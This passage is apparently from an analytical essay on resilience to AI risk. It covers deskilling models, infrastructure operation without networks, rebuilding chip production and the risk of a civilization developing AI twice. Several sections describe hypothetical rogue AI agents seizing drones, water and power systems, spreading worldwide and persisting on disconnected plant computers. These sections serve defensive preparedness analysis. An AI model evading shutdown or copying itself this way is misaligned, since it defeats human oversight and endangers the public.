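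dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. They forget at a rate β. A small residual ability, ε, lets them start again from almost nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, and also when others delegate.

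When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people delegate nothing and keep their full capability, or they delegate everything and lose it. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold near 0.85, where the drop is steepest. This threshold depends on the random variation, because without it the state in which people delegate nothing becomes unstable only at K = 1.

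The team calculated K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. By this measure, the world passed the threshold more than three years ago, yet businesses were using AI only lightly at the start of 2026. Even when AI scores highly on tests, people evidently don't hand over their work to it as quickly as they do in the model.

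### How well does the model fit the evidence?

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to several fields with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) / t

The Polish doctors' relative decline of 21% in 12 weeks gives β = 0.02 per week. But some β will fit any single number exactly, so the perfect match does not test the model. Not all of the numbers are declines. The 17% from the Turkish school is a difference between two groups of students. The 38% for pilots appears to be the six of 16 in Casner's simulator who flew the wrong heading after breaking off a landing. Park and colleagues credit that figure to *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), a study of what pilots think about while the automation is flying.

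The more serious test uses 102 national maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. However, scores differ much more between countries than they change within one, so a model can fit well overall while explaining little of the change over time. New curricula, changes in who attends school and the pandemic may all have affected the scores, and the last tests predate ChatGPT's release. Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish a cause, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

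Their most alarming conclusion is that the loss is practically irreversible. While the AI is still available, the model does keep people dependent. But if the AI vanishes, D drops to zero and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

This is positive whenever H is below 1, so capability always comes back. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.05, climbing from 1% of full capability to 50% takes about 78 time units if ε is 0.01, and 28 if ε is 0.25. The paper's supplement gives roughly 2,000 units for a start from zero, but solving the equation gives about 92. A unit has no fixed length, because the team measured forgetting per session in one field and per week or month in others. The 78 units would be a year and a half if a unit is a week, or six and a half years if it is a month. Both are far shorter than the "centuries" that the paper warns of.

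The slow start also follows from the choice of equation, which makes learning depend on what people can already do. If they learned at a rate of α(1 − H) instead, capability would take 14 units to rise from 1% to 50%. The original equation is reasonable for a skill that nobody is left to teach, but too pessimistic if teachers remain. An average capability of 0.1 could mean that everyone has a tenth of the skill, or that one person in ten has all of it. In the second case, if each skilled person trained two others a year, 90% would have the skill after two years.

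The model also gives estimates of how much unaided practice would help, at K = 0.9:

| Share of work done without AI | Average capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasize that requiring 20% practice, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than requiring none, but it still leaves people with less than a third of their full capability. The model supports regular practice in general, though it has not been tested well enough to set the number of days.

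### When an organization forgets

A company can lose an ability when people leave, even if no employee has forgotten anything. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term *capability debris* for the loss of judgment and expertise that remains after an organization withdraws an AI system. Managers tend to assume that the old abilities will return on their own. Frimpong's two main cases are weak evidence of such a loss. One is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented how it affected recruiters afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The damage is thoroughly documented, but it came from the false accusations, not from lost skill.

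A case from before chatbots fits better. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using a program for fixed-asset accounting. It became obvious only then that the accountants no longer fully understood the work. They had to relearn it, and they managed to do so while everything else in the firm was running normally.

Experts are harder to replace when no apprentices have been trained. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI output looks so much like the work of skilled staff that managers stop hiring beginners, so nobody learns from the experts before they retire. The paper is theoretical and has no new data. There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations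 most exposed to AI, though higher interest rates and cuts after the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

A hiring freeze can look harmless for a long time. Suppose careers last 40 years and a firm's staff are evenly spread across them. Ten years after the firm stops hiring, it has lost a quarter of its people, and everyone left has at least ten years' experience. After thirty years, the only people who can do the work are within ten years of retirement. If the AI failed then, they could teach new hires well, but they would have at most ten years to do it before the last of them retired.

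### Code and proofs that nobody has understood

People can only lose skills they once had, and AI now produces work that no person has ever understood. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, would take a person about eight months of full-time work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in three and a half months, with one engineer driving most of the work.

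Big programs have long been too large for one person to know in full, but usually somebody had written each part and could explain it. When AI rewrites an existing program, the engineers still know the old version and can go back to it. A large program that AI had designed from the start would be much harder to maintain without AI. People could still read the code, but they might not find out why it handles a rare case strangely, and the reason might be important.

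One answer is to have a computer check what people can't. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs about the security of 123 software libraries. An engineer who runs the checker can rely on the proven property without following the argument. Such proofs are valuable while computers work, and would make software safer to restart after a shutdown, but they wouldn't show anyone how to adapt a library to salvaged hardware.

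Mathematicians are having a similar argument. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Experts can reach that understanding by studying an AI's proof. A research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and Scott Aaronson reported in November that human experts had read and understood the proof. But this took experts with the time and interest to read it, and AI is now producing proofs faster than such people can absorb them.

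Survivors could do without most of this mathematics for a century, but they would need to understand industrial processes much sooner. If AI has tuned a chemical plant and nobody knows why the settings work, later engineers could be unable to reproduce the process, just as the weapons engineers couldn't reproduce Fogbank because they didn't know which impurity mattered.

### Using AI to spread skills

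AI could also leave more people with useful skills than before. The tutoring version of GPT-4 shows that changing its instructions can remove most of the harm to learning, and *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own studies when rules barred it from giving answers. AI can also write manuals for old systems whose builders left none, and interview experts about their methods before they retire. People who delegate one task have more time to get good at another, although in a two-skill version of Park and colleagues' model, this benefit disappears once AI is good at both.

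Recovery depends on what people still have when the AI is gone. A manual helps if someone has printed it and tried it out. The better an AI assistant is, the less reason people have to write down its answers, so even one that answers every question perfectly may leave nothing behind.

### Practice, licences and apprentices

Aviation has the longest experience with required practice. American pilots who have not flown for six months are not allowed to fly on instruments alone, while the limit for flying by sight is almost two years. Casner and colleagues trace this difference to research on how quickly each kind of skill fades. But rules can require the wrong kind of practice. The pilots in their study who had sometimes rehearsed instrument failures did no better than the others when instruments failed in the simulator, possibly because airlines drill the same few failures each time.

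A manual-operation licence could apply this lesson elsewhere. An organization that runs an essential service would be allowed to rely on AI only if its staff regularly showed that they could manage without it, which for electricity and water companies includes working equipment by hand. Examiners should give no warning and choose faults that the staff haven't seen before, because a test that everyone can rehearse would mostly measure how well they had rehearsed.

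Practising without AI can harm the people who depend on the work. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the AI accounted for the whole gap, doctors practising without it would find polyps in about 76 fewer patients per thousand. Doctors could practise on recordings instead, with the AI's marks hidden until they had given their own answer. Programmers and accountants can practise on real work more safely, since a colleague or an AI can check the result before anyone uses it.

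Apprenticeships cost more, and a firm that pays for one may lose the apprentice to a competitor. Governments would probably have to share the cost for skills that matter mainly in a disaster. But the number of apprentices can be small, because recovery needs some people who can do the work and teach it, not a whole workforce. If careers last 40 years, a region that wants 20 people who can run its power grid without AI has to train one person every two years.

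## Running without networks or computing: exercises, outages and models

Twenty people who can run a power grid without AI still need a grid that works without it. Many plants depend on remote control centres, suppliers' computers and time signals sent over a network. An attack or accident could cut these connections, and after an AI disaster a government might well cut them deliberately.

### Switching it off on purpose

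Organizations already run without computers on a small scale. In May 2021 Ireland's health service discovered ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, and turned off all its computer systems to stop it from spreading. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. Six days later the attackers handed over the unlocking key for free, but staff didn't get every server running again until September. One week before the Irish attack, Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, stopped pumping for five days, although the attackers had reached only its business computers.

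Governments have shut down networks across whole countries. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet and phones for about two days in 2025, flights stopped, banks could not work normally and aid agencies lost touch with their staff.

Stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet, according to Vox. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, found in a November 2025 paper that global measures of this kind would be unreliable and do enormous damage. A government could therefore shut down its networks and still fail to stop the AI. If hospitals and waterworks could run offline, the government could at least act sooner, and it wouldn't have to reconnect after a few days to restore the water supply.

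### RAND's rogue-AI exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in a RAND exercise approached such a decision. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all playing the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

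In the first half, they learn that an unknown attacker has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and that 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

Participants in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vital infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it. They wanted to know which systems were most vulnerable and how to take them offline, but had little more than the government's general list of critical sectors. They also had no estimate of how much harm a shutdown would do. Most of their other choices depended on who they thought was responsible. A Chinese attack seemed to require military preparations around Taiwan, while a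 rogue AI required rapid cooperation with China, and they couldn't do both.

In one session, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone networks they needed to organize a response. Within each of two groups, some people wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others expected civilians to wreck equipment the country would need.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed people would ask for, but weak evidence of what would work. RAND wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere, which guaranteed much of the pessimism about stopping it. During the exercise, no company refused an order and nobody ran short of food. Each session also ended before the participants had to run a disconnected country or decide when to reconnect it.

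An earlier exercise came closer to that problem. In December 2024, over 200 people from 70 organizations met at the research organization MITRE to rehearse a long cyber conflict. MITRE (2025) concluded that infrastructure operators had been preparing for isolated incidents and needed to prepare for conflicts lasting weeks or months.

### CI Fortify

On May 5, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked operators of essential services to prepare to keep working in isolation for "weeks to months". Its guidance, called CI Fortify, is a response to hostile states, above all China, but most of the same preparations would help if the intruder were an AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to assume that phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable in a conflict and that intruders already have some access to their control systems. CISA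 modelled the programme on the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which set a target of three months.

The guidance centres on *operational technology*, the computers that control pumps, switches and other machinery. A company that can disconnect these from its office computers can keep its machinery running when ransomware gets into the office network. Colonial Pipeline shut down partly because it couldn't be sure the attack would stay on its office computers.

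A more detailed guide, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with the United States and other partners, explains how to prepare. An operator first identifies the smallest set of machines that can deliver the service, and how much power or water its most important customers need. Staff then list every connection to those machines and build points where they can cut it. In the guide's example, an imaginary electricity company disconnects in five steps:

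1. It ends access to the control systems for people working from home.
2. It ends remote access from its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between office and control networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control networks.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

A plant may have dependencies that nobody remembers. Its control system might get the time from the internet or check passwords on an office server, and could run normally for days after losing those connections before it stopped. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that recovery can depend on licensing servers. Operators should practise isolating all their vital systems together, because testing them one at a time could miss shared dependencies. The guide also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan.

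CISA also wants operators to be able to recover from damage that isolation fails to prevent. It advises them to document their systems, keep backups, and practise replacing broken components or working by hand. An isolated operator would have to recover with whatever was on site. It would also miss security updates and have to carry files in on USB sticks, which could bring in new infections.

Working by hand is much easier in a single building than across a region. A power company with 500 substations would need about 2,500 people to keep someone at each one around the clock. A security executive quoted in an article on longform.social said many operators couldn't name the suppliers they depend on.

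Isolation alone won't remove an intruder, as Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. His company sells products that control access inside networks, but the objection is sound. If a rogue AI had copied itself onto a plant's computers, the copy would still be there after the plant disconnected.

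CISA had begun pilot assessments by the time it published the guidance but declined to name the participants, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. Participation is voluntary. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* notes that the programme also leaves open who will pay. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, expects many companies to refuse because they would have to keep a great deal of equipment on standby. New York's fund for cybersecurity grants to small water utilities totals only $2.5 million.

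CISA's regional offices, which carry out much of the assessment work, have lost many of their staff. The agency got permission to hire 329 people across its offices and divisions, but Alger (2026) reported in September, in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, that it would reduce its services for critical infrastructure after budget cuts. Its new strategic plan emphasizes dependence on suppliers and mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

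### The case for making it compulsory

In *Ready for Life without the Internet?*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg (2026) says he thinks governments should require this kind of preparation. He doubts that anyone can halt AI research, because it is easier to hide than work on nuclear weapons and governments won't agree to punish it severely enough. An AI could do much less harm without networked computers, but switching off networks today would cause so much chaos that "AI would be superfluous", because almost every organization now relies on them.

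Weinberg's remedy is *non-network redundancy*, which would require every government agency, utility, hospital and large firm to have the equipment and trained staff, as well as the plans, to function with all computer networks down. He concedes that this would be neither easy nor cheap, but sees it as a familiar kind of rule, like those on workplace safety. He presents it as an extension of CI Fortify.

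The proposal has a large advantage over a ban on AI research in that it doesn't need a treaty, since a country that can run its waterworks offline benefits even if no other country can. Within a country, there is a good argument for a legal requirement, because a company that pays for standby equipment has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, which gives each firm a reason to wait for the others.

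Whether the rule would be worth its cost depends on how likely a shutdown is. To use invented numbers, a rule that cost 0.1% of national income a year and saved 10% of a year's income in a shutdown would pay for itself if shutdowns happened more than once a century. It would also reduce losses from storms and ordinary cyberattacks, which are much more common.

Enforcement is harder than Weinberg implies by comparing it with workplace safety. An inspector can read a plan quickly, but can't tell whether it works without a real disconnection, and disconnecting a hospital could hurt patients. The rule also covers too many firms, including film-streaming companies, which can't do anything useful without a network as a city's food wholesaler can. Starting with water, power, hospitals, food and payments would achieve most of the benefit at much lower cost.

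Preparing to run without networks also carries a political risk. Governments that shut down the internet during protests would find it easier to do so if shutdowns barely disrupted the rest of the economy.

### Cash, radio and data abroad

Some countries have parts of such a system. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Sweden's central bank and the payments industry set a target of July 2026 for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down. The terminal stores the payment and sends it later. This means the terminal still needs electricity, and someone has to bear the loss if the account is empty.

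The United States has equipped 77 radio stations with generators and backup transmitters so that the government can reach more than 90% of the population. People can hear them on a wind-up or battery radio. By the end of 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total grid failure, and all of it within five days.

Estonia keeps copies of its most important state records, such as the land and population registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg that has the legal status of an embassy. Keeping copies elsewhere could prevent a loss like South Korea's in September 2025, when a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon destroyed a storage system that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files. The system had no backup because officials had considered it too large to copy.

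The data Estonia stores in Luxembourg would survive a fire or an invasion at home. In a worldwide network shutdown, Estonia would have to send someone to collect the disks.

### What outages show

Officials found no evidence that a cluster of outages in November 2026 was connected, though it looked to many people like one large attack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that officials said the outages were not cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 had problems for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and that airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on November 13 alone. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration had caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages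 are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines also had trouble.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation. If 50 outages large enough to make the national news happened independently each year, about one week a year would have four or more.

There may still be an indirect link through AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe how organizations are hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has found, and a hurried fix can break something else. Many organizations apply the same fixes in the same weeks, so a defence against attack can make many of them fail at once. That happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them couldn't go online to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

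Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system is complex and there is little slack between its parts. Slack can also come from outside the system, and recoveries from large outages have depended heavily on it.

| Outage | What stopped | Longest interruption | What the restart relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Electricity, after Hurricane Maria | About 11 months | Crews and parts from the mainland |
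| Irish health service, 2021 | Computer systems | About 4 months | A key from the attackers |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows computers in many countries | Over a week | Technicians who could reach each machine |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Electricity | About 16 hours | Hydroelectric plants, and power from France and Morocco |

A dead grid is hard to restart because most large power stations need electricity before they can produce any. Operators begin with the few that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones, and use these to start the others. They reconnect homes and factories in small blocks, since a mismatch between supply and demand can bring the grid down again. They need working phones throughout, and the batteries that operate switches in substations may last less than a day. Spain and Portugal restored power before their batteries ran out, but they had electricity from France,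 which wouldn't have been available if all of Europe had lost power.

Even a short blackout can kill people. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) studied the August 2003 blackout in New York, which lasted little more than a day in most of the city. Deaths rose by 28%, and most of the roughly 90 extra deaths were from disease rather than accidents.

Puerto Rico has the best data on a long blackout. Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households after Hurricane Maria and found that, in the last months of 2017, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone service. They attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. They estimated 4,645 extra deaths, with an uncertainty range of 793 to 8,498. A later George Washington University study used death records and estimated 2,975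 extra deaths over a slightly longer period.

The second estimate is about one death for every 1,100 islanders. Some of these people died because of the hurricane's damage to homes and roads, so the blackout alone probably killed fewer. On the other hand, ships brought food, fuel and generators the whole time.

### Food and messages without industry

There is no record of what happens when such help never comes. The often-repeated claim that 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the national grid goes back to William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*. At a congressional hearing in 2008, the chairman of a government commission on electromagnetic attack said the figure was in the right range, but offered no calculation.

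Water would be the first problem, because city supplies depend on electric pumps and treatment works. Food would last somewhat longer. Moersdorf and colleagues' estimate that yields would eventually fall by 35% to 48% without industrial inputs sounds like certain famine, but people eat only part of what farmers grow. Emily Cassidy and colleagues (2013) calculated that 55% of the calories in the world's crops go directly to people, 36% to animals, and 9% to biofuel and other uses. Meat, milk and eggs return about 12% of the calories in the feed. People therefore get

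0.55 + 0.12 × 0.36 ≈ 59%

of the calories in the harvest. If yields fell by 40% and people ate all the crops themselves, they would get 60% of today's harvest, about as much as now. If yields fell by 48%, they would get about an eighth less than now.

David Denkenberger, Joshua Pearce and colleagues similarly found in *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016) that the world could feed everyone without industry if people planted more land, stopped feeding edible crops to animals, and wasted less food. Farmers would use hand tools and draught animals, and sailing ships would carry food to places that couldn't grow enough. Denkenberger also worked on the yield study, so the two studies aren't independent.

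These calculations show that enough food could exist, but harvesting and delivering it is a separate problem. A worker with a scythe cuts roughly a third of a hectare of wheat a day, so cutting alone would take over 200 people two weeks on a 1,000-hectare farm that one or two combine harvesters normally handle. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920. It now has about 7 million horses, and few have ever pulled a plough. Trade would matter a great deal, because the regions with the largest losses are often today's food exporters.

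None of this could happen quickly unless people knew what to do, so Denkenberger and colleagues recommend a backup radio network. Shortwave signals bounce between the upper atmosphere and the ground, so a transmitter that runs on a car battery can sometimes reach another continent without satellites or cables. At 300 bits per second, a slow rate for such a link, a page of plain text takes 80 seconds to send and a 300-page manual takes nearly seven hours. The United States has over 700,000 licensed amateur operators, some of whom relayed messages for the Red Cross in Puerto Rico after the hurricane.

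In 2021, Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues modeled whether money would do more for the long-term future if spent on preparing for a loss of industry or on AI safety. In both versions of their model, the first money spent on preparation had about a 99% chance of doing more. After $30 million, that chance fell to 88% in one version and 50% in the other. The inputs were guesses, some from a poll at an effective altruism conference and some from one member of the team, and Denkenberger runs an organization that works on such preparation. Early spending on preparation is plausibly worthwhile, since almost nobody has funded it and a few radios and printed plans cost little, but the case for ranking it above AI safety is much weaker.

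### Rebuilding chip production

Survivors could farm, generate electricity and run railways long before they could make a modern chip. Manufacturers turn quartz into silicon and purify it until it contains fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. They grow the silicon into a single crystal, slice it into wafers, and use light to print patterns on them layer by layer. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. If each of a thousand steps succeeded 99% of the time, only about four chips in 100,000 would work, compared with 37% of chips if each step succeeded 99.9% of the time.

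Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the printing machines for the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped both mines in 2024. They were working again within weeks, but they had roads, power and customers when they reopened.

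Such a chain is fragile even if most of it survives. If chip-making depended on 50 suppliers that nobody could replace, and each had a 90% chance of surviving a disaster, there would be a 0.5% chance that all 50 survived. People could eventually find substitutes, but they would need engineers, money and other working industries. Chip factories also need chips to operate, so survivors would have to use some of their last good computers to make new ones.

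Old chips would remain useful for years, often outlasting the fans, batteries and capacitors around them. Heat speeds up their ageing, much as it speeds up the decay of storage media. If the energy barrier is 67.5 kilojoules per mole, a common assumption for chips, one that runs at 45°C ages about 17 times more slowly than one at 85°C. Survivors could make their machines last longer by running them cool and slowly, and by taking parts from broken ones.

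The number of working machines would still fall. If a billion survived and half of those remaining failed every five years, about a million would be left after 50 years. Some would become unusable much earlier because they depend on a company that no longer exists. For example, an erased iPhone must contact Apple before it will work again.

The programmer Virgil Dupras began Collapse OS in 2019 as an operating system for use when modern computers are no longer available. It runs on very simple processors such as the Z80, a 1976 design that manufacturers put into home computers, calculators and many other devices. With it, a user can write programs, build a new copy of the system and program other salvaged chips. Dupras later wrote Dusk OS for the more powerful machines that people would still have in the first years after a collapse.

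Most survivors would do better with an ordinary laptop for as long as they could keep one working. But simple chips such as the Z80 are easier to reuse because people can solder their large pins by hand, whereas a phone's main chip is nearly useless off its own circuit board. The Z80 won't always be plentiful, though, since its maker, Zilog, stopped taking orders for the original version in 2024. Collapse OS would also be useful after an AI had tampered with software, because it is small enough for one person to read and understand completely, which nobody can do with Windows.

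The first new chips would probably resemble those of around 1970. Intel's first processor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its designers checked the layout by eye and cut the patterns by hand. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student, made a chip in a garage in New Jersey with 100 transistors, each about the same size as Intel's. He bought the wafers and chemicals, and used second-hand laboratory equipment that survivors might not find. Simple chips therefore don't need a giant factory, if somebody can still supply very pure materials.

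A chip like that could run a calculator or a set of traffic lights. The industry took about 35 years to get from Intel's first processor to chips with a billion transistors, and it had billions of customers and used each generation of computers to design the next. Survivors might have good textbooks, but they would have far fewer workers and customers. In the meantime, they could run much of industry without chips, as people did in the 1950s, using relays, vacuum tubes and compressed-air controls. They would have to rebuild many machines first, because a modern engine or pump often won't run without the chip that controls it.

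## Would a rebuilt civilization develop dangerous AI again?

Once survivors could make powerful chips again, they could also build advanced AI, and they might know no more about controlling it than people did before the disaster. In a *rerun*, a rebuilt civilization develops advanced AI a second time. In December 2025, MacAskill published a draft about reruns and named the extra danger they bring Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill again each time it rolled down. He wrote the draft in about a day with heavy help from AI and posted it to collect objections, some of which change the conclusion.

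### How much risk a rerun adds

Let p be the chance that humanity's first passage ends in permanent ruin, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Let q (unrelated to the earlier Q) be the chance that people who come through it later suffer a catastrophic setback. The simplest version allows one setback and makes the rerun exactly as dangerous as the first passage. People come through the first passage with probability 1 − p, suffer a setback with probability q, and then meet ruin in the rerun with probability p. The total is

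total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

If p and q are both 10%, the rerun adds 0.9 percentage points and the total is 10.9%.

Setbacks could also happen repeatedly. Let E be the chance of eventual ruin for a civilization at the start of any passage. It meets ruin in that passage with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q it comes through, suffers a setback and returns to the start, where its chance of eventual ruin is E again. So

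E = p + (1 − p)qE

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With both at 10%, E is 0.10 / 0.91, or about 11.0%. Third and later passages add little to E at these values because a second setback is so unlikely. If q were 50%, E would be about 18%.

MacAskill expects a second attempt at developing AI to be more dangerous than the first. In his example, the first attempt carries a 5% risk, the second carries 20%, and the chance of a setback that leads to a second attempt is 10%. The second attempt then adds 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1.9 percentage points, which is nearly two-fifths of the risk from the first. If both attempts were equally risky, the second would add only about 0.5 points. Most of the added risk therefore depends on his view that present-day society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, and that its replacement would probably do worse. This view can't be tested against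 a sample of other civilizations, because there isn't one.

The argument matters most for disasters that rarely cause extinction. Ord puts the direct risk of permanent ruin from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets civilization back after people have developed advanced AI. With a rerun risk of 10%, this adds 0.5 percentage points, five times the direct risk.

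All of these inputs are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a warning that people who offer probabilities of AI doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". The value of q is even harder to estimate because it describes a world that doesn't exist yet.

### Preventing setbacks or making the first passage safer

The formula for E shows how much a small change in each risk is worth:

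change in E per unit of p = (1 − q) / (1 − (1 − p)q)²

change in E per unit of q = p(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − p)q)²

When p and q are both 10%, cutting p, the first-run risk, by one percentage point lowers E by about 1.09 points, while cutting q by one point lowers it by about 0.11. The effect of cutting p is ten times as large because people face p in every passage, whereas q only creates extra passages. Preventing setbacks lowers E more per point only if p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. If p is 10%, q would have to exceed 91%.

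One commenter on the draft questioned comparing the risks per percentage point, since many projects reduce a risk by a fraction of its size. For cuts of the same fraction, preventing setbacks does more good when q is greater than 1 / (2 − p), which is about 53% when p is 10%. The gap also narrows if the rerun is riskier than the first run. In MacAskill's example with 5% and 20%, reducing the first-run risk by one percentage point does about five times as much good as reducing q by one point.

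So the argument rarely makes preventing setbacks the first priority for someone who cares only about permanent ruin. It does make them worth preventing if that takes far fewer resources than making AI safer, and preventing a nuclear war would save an enormous number of lives in any case.

MacAskill also suggests that some donors save money to spend after advanced AI arrives, when setbacks will still be possible. The savings would help prevent a setback, but a collapse would probably wipe them out, so they are a poor way to pay for rebuilding.

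### Disasters before and after alignment

*Alignment knowledge* is knowledge of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A disaster that strikes before anyone has aligned advanced AI delays a danger people would have had to face anyway. If it strikes afterwards, they have to face that danger a second time.

Many disasters would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a collapse is certain, that going through the whole dangerous period carries a 10% risk, and that a rebuilt civilization would face the same risk again. If the collapse comes before the dangerous period begins, the total risk is still 10%. If it comes halfway through, after people have lived through a 5% risk, the total is 14.5%. If it comes after the period ends, the total is 19%.

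According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If that is still roughly right, a collapse in 2026 from a pandemic or a nuclear war would mostly postpone humanity's first pass through the dangerous period of AI development. A failed AI takeover could only happen well into that period, so its survivors would have to go through most of the danger again.

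MacAskill's draft was unclear about when the first passage ends. It defined the end as the point when there is stable, aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and reasonably good global governance, but then discussed disasters that come soon after human-level AI. When a commenter pointed this out, he agreed that the relevant moment is when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. Commenters also questioned his threshold of 100 years. Losing ten years' progress could force a rerun if every aligned system were destroyed, while a society that lost a century of industry but kept one aligned system running might not need a rerun.

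One commenter thought 10% was too high an estimate of the chance of a serious setback once aligned superintelligence exists, because pandemics can't kill robots, robots don't need farms, and a handful of AI systems could hold the practical expertise of nearly every trade. MacAskill answers that several rival powers might control such systems, that AI could make biological weapons cheap before anyone had built good defences, and that there would be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades. Both points are compatible if the risk is high at first and falls as robots take over more of the work of keeping society going. The risk from war and cyberattacks would not fall in the same way, since they can destroy machines as well as people.

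MacAskill also thinks that a world with one dominant, trusted coalition would suffer fewer setbacks than a world with several armed rivals, though he worries about what a bad coalition would do with its power. Peter Salib, a law professor, replies that trying to become dominant could itself cause a setback. A nuclear-armed government that saw a rival about to take permanent control might attack first, even if the rival meant well.

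### What survival says about the danger

The formulas treat each passage as an independent event. But most disagreement about AI risk is about facts nobody knows yet, such as whether alignment is easy or hard. A commenter compared this to a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, the chance of heads may be 50%, but if the first toss comes up heads, every later toss will too. If alignment were like that, people who had succeeded once would face no risk in a rerun.

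The truth is probably in between. Suppose people give equal credence to a risk of 2% and a risk of 18%, which average 10%. They come through the first passage 98% of the time in the safer case and 82% of the time in the more dangerous one. After they have survived, their credence in the safer case should rise to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82) ≈ 54.4%

The rerun risk is then 0.544 × 2% + 0.456 × 18%, or about 9.3%. In general,

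rerun risk = average risk − variance / (1 − average risk)

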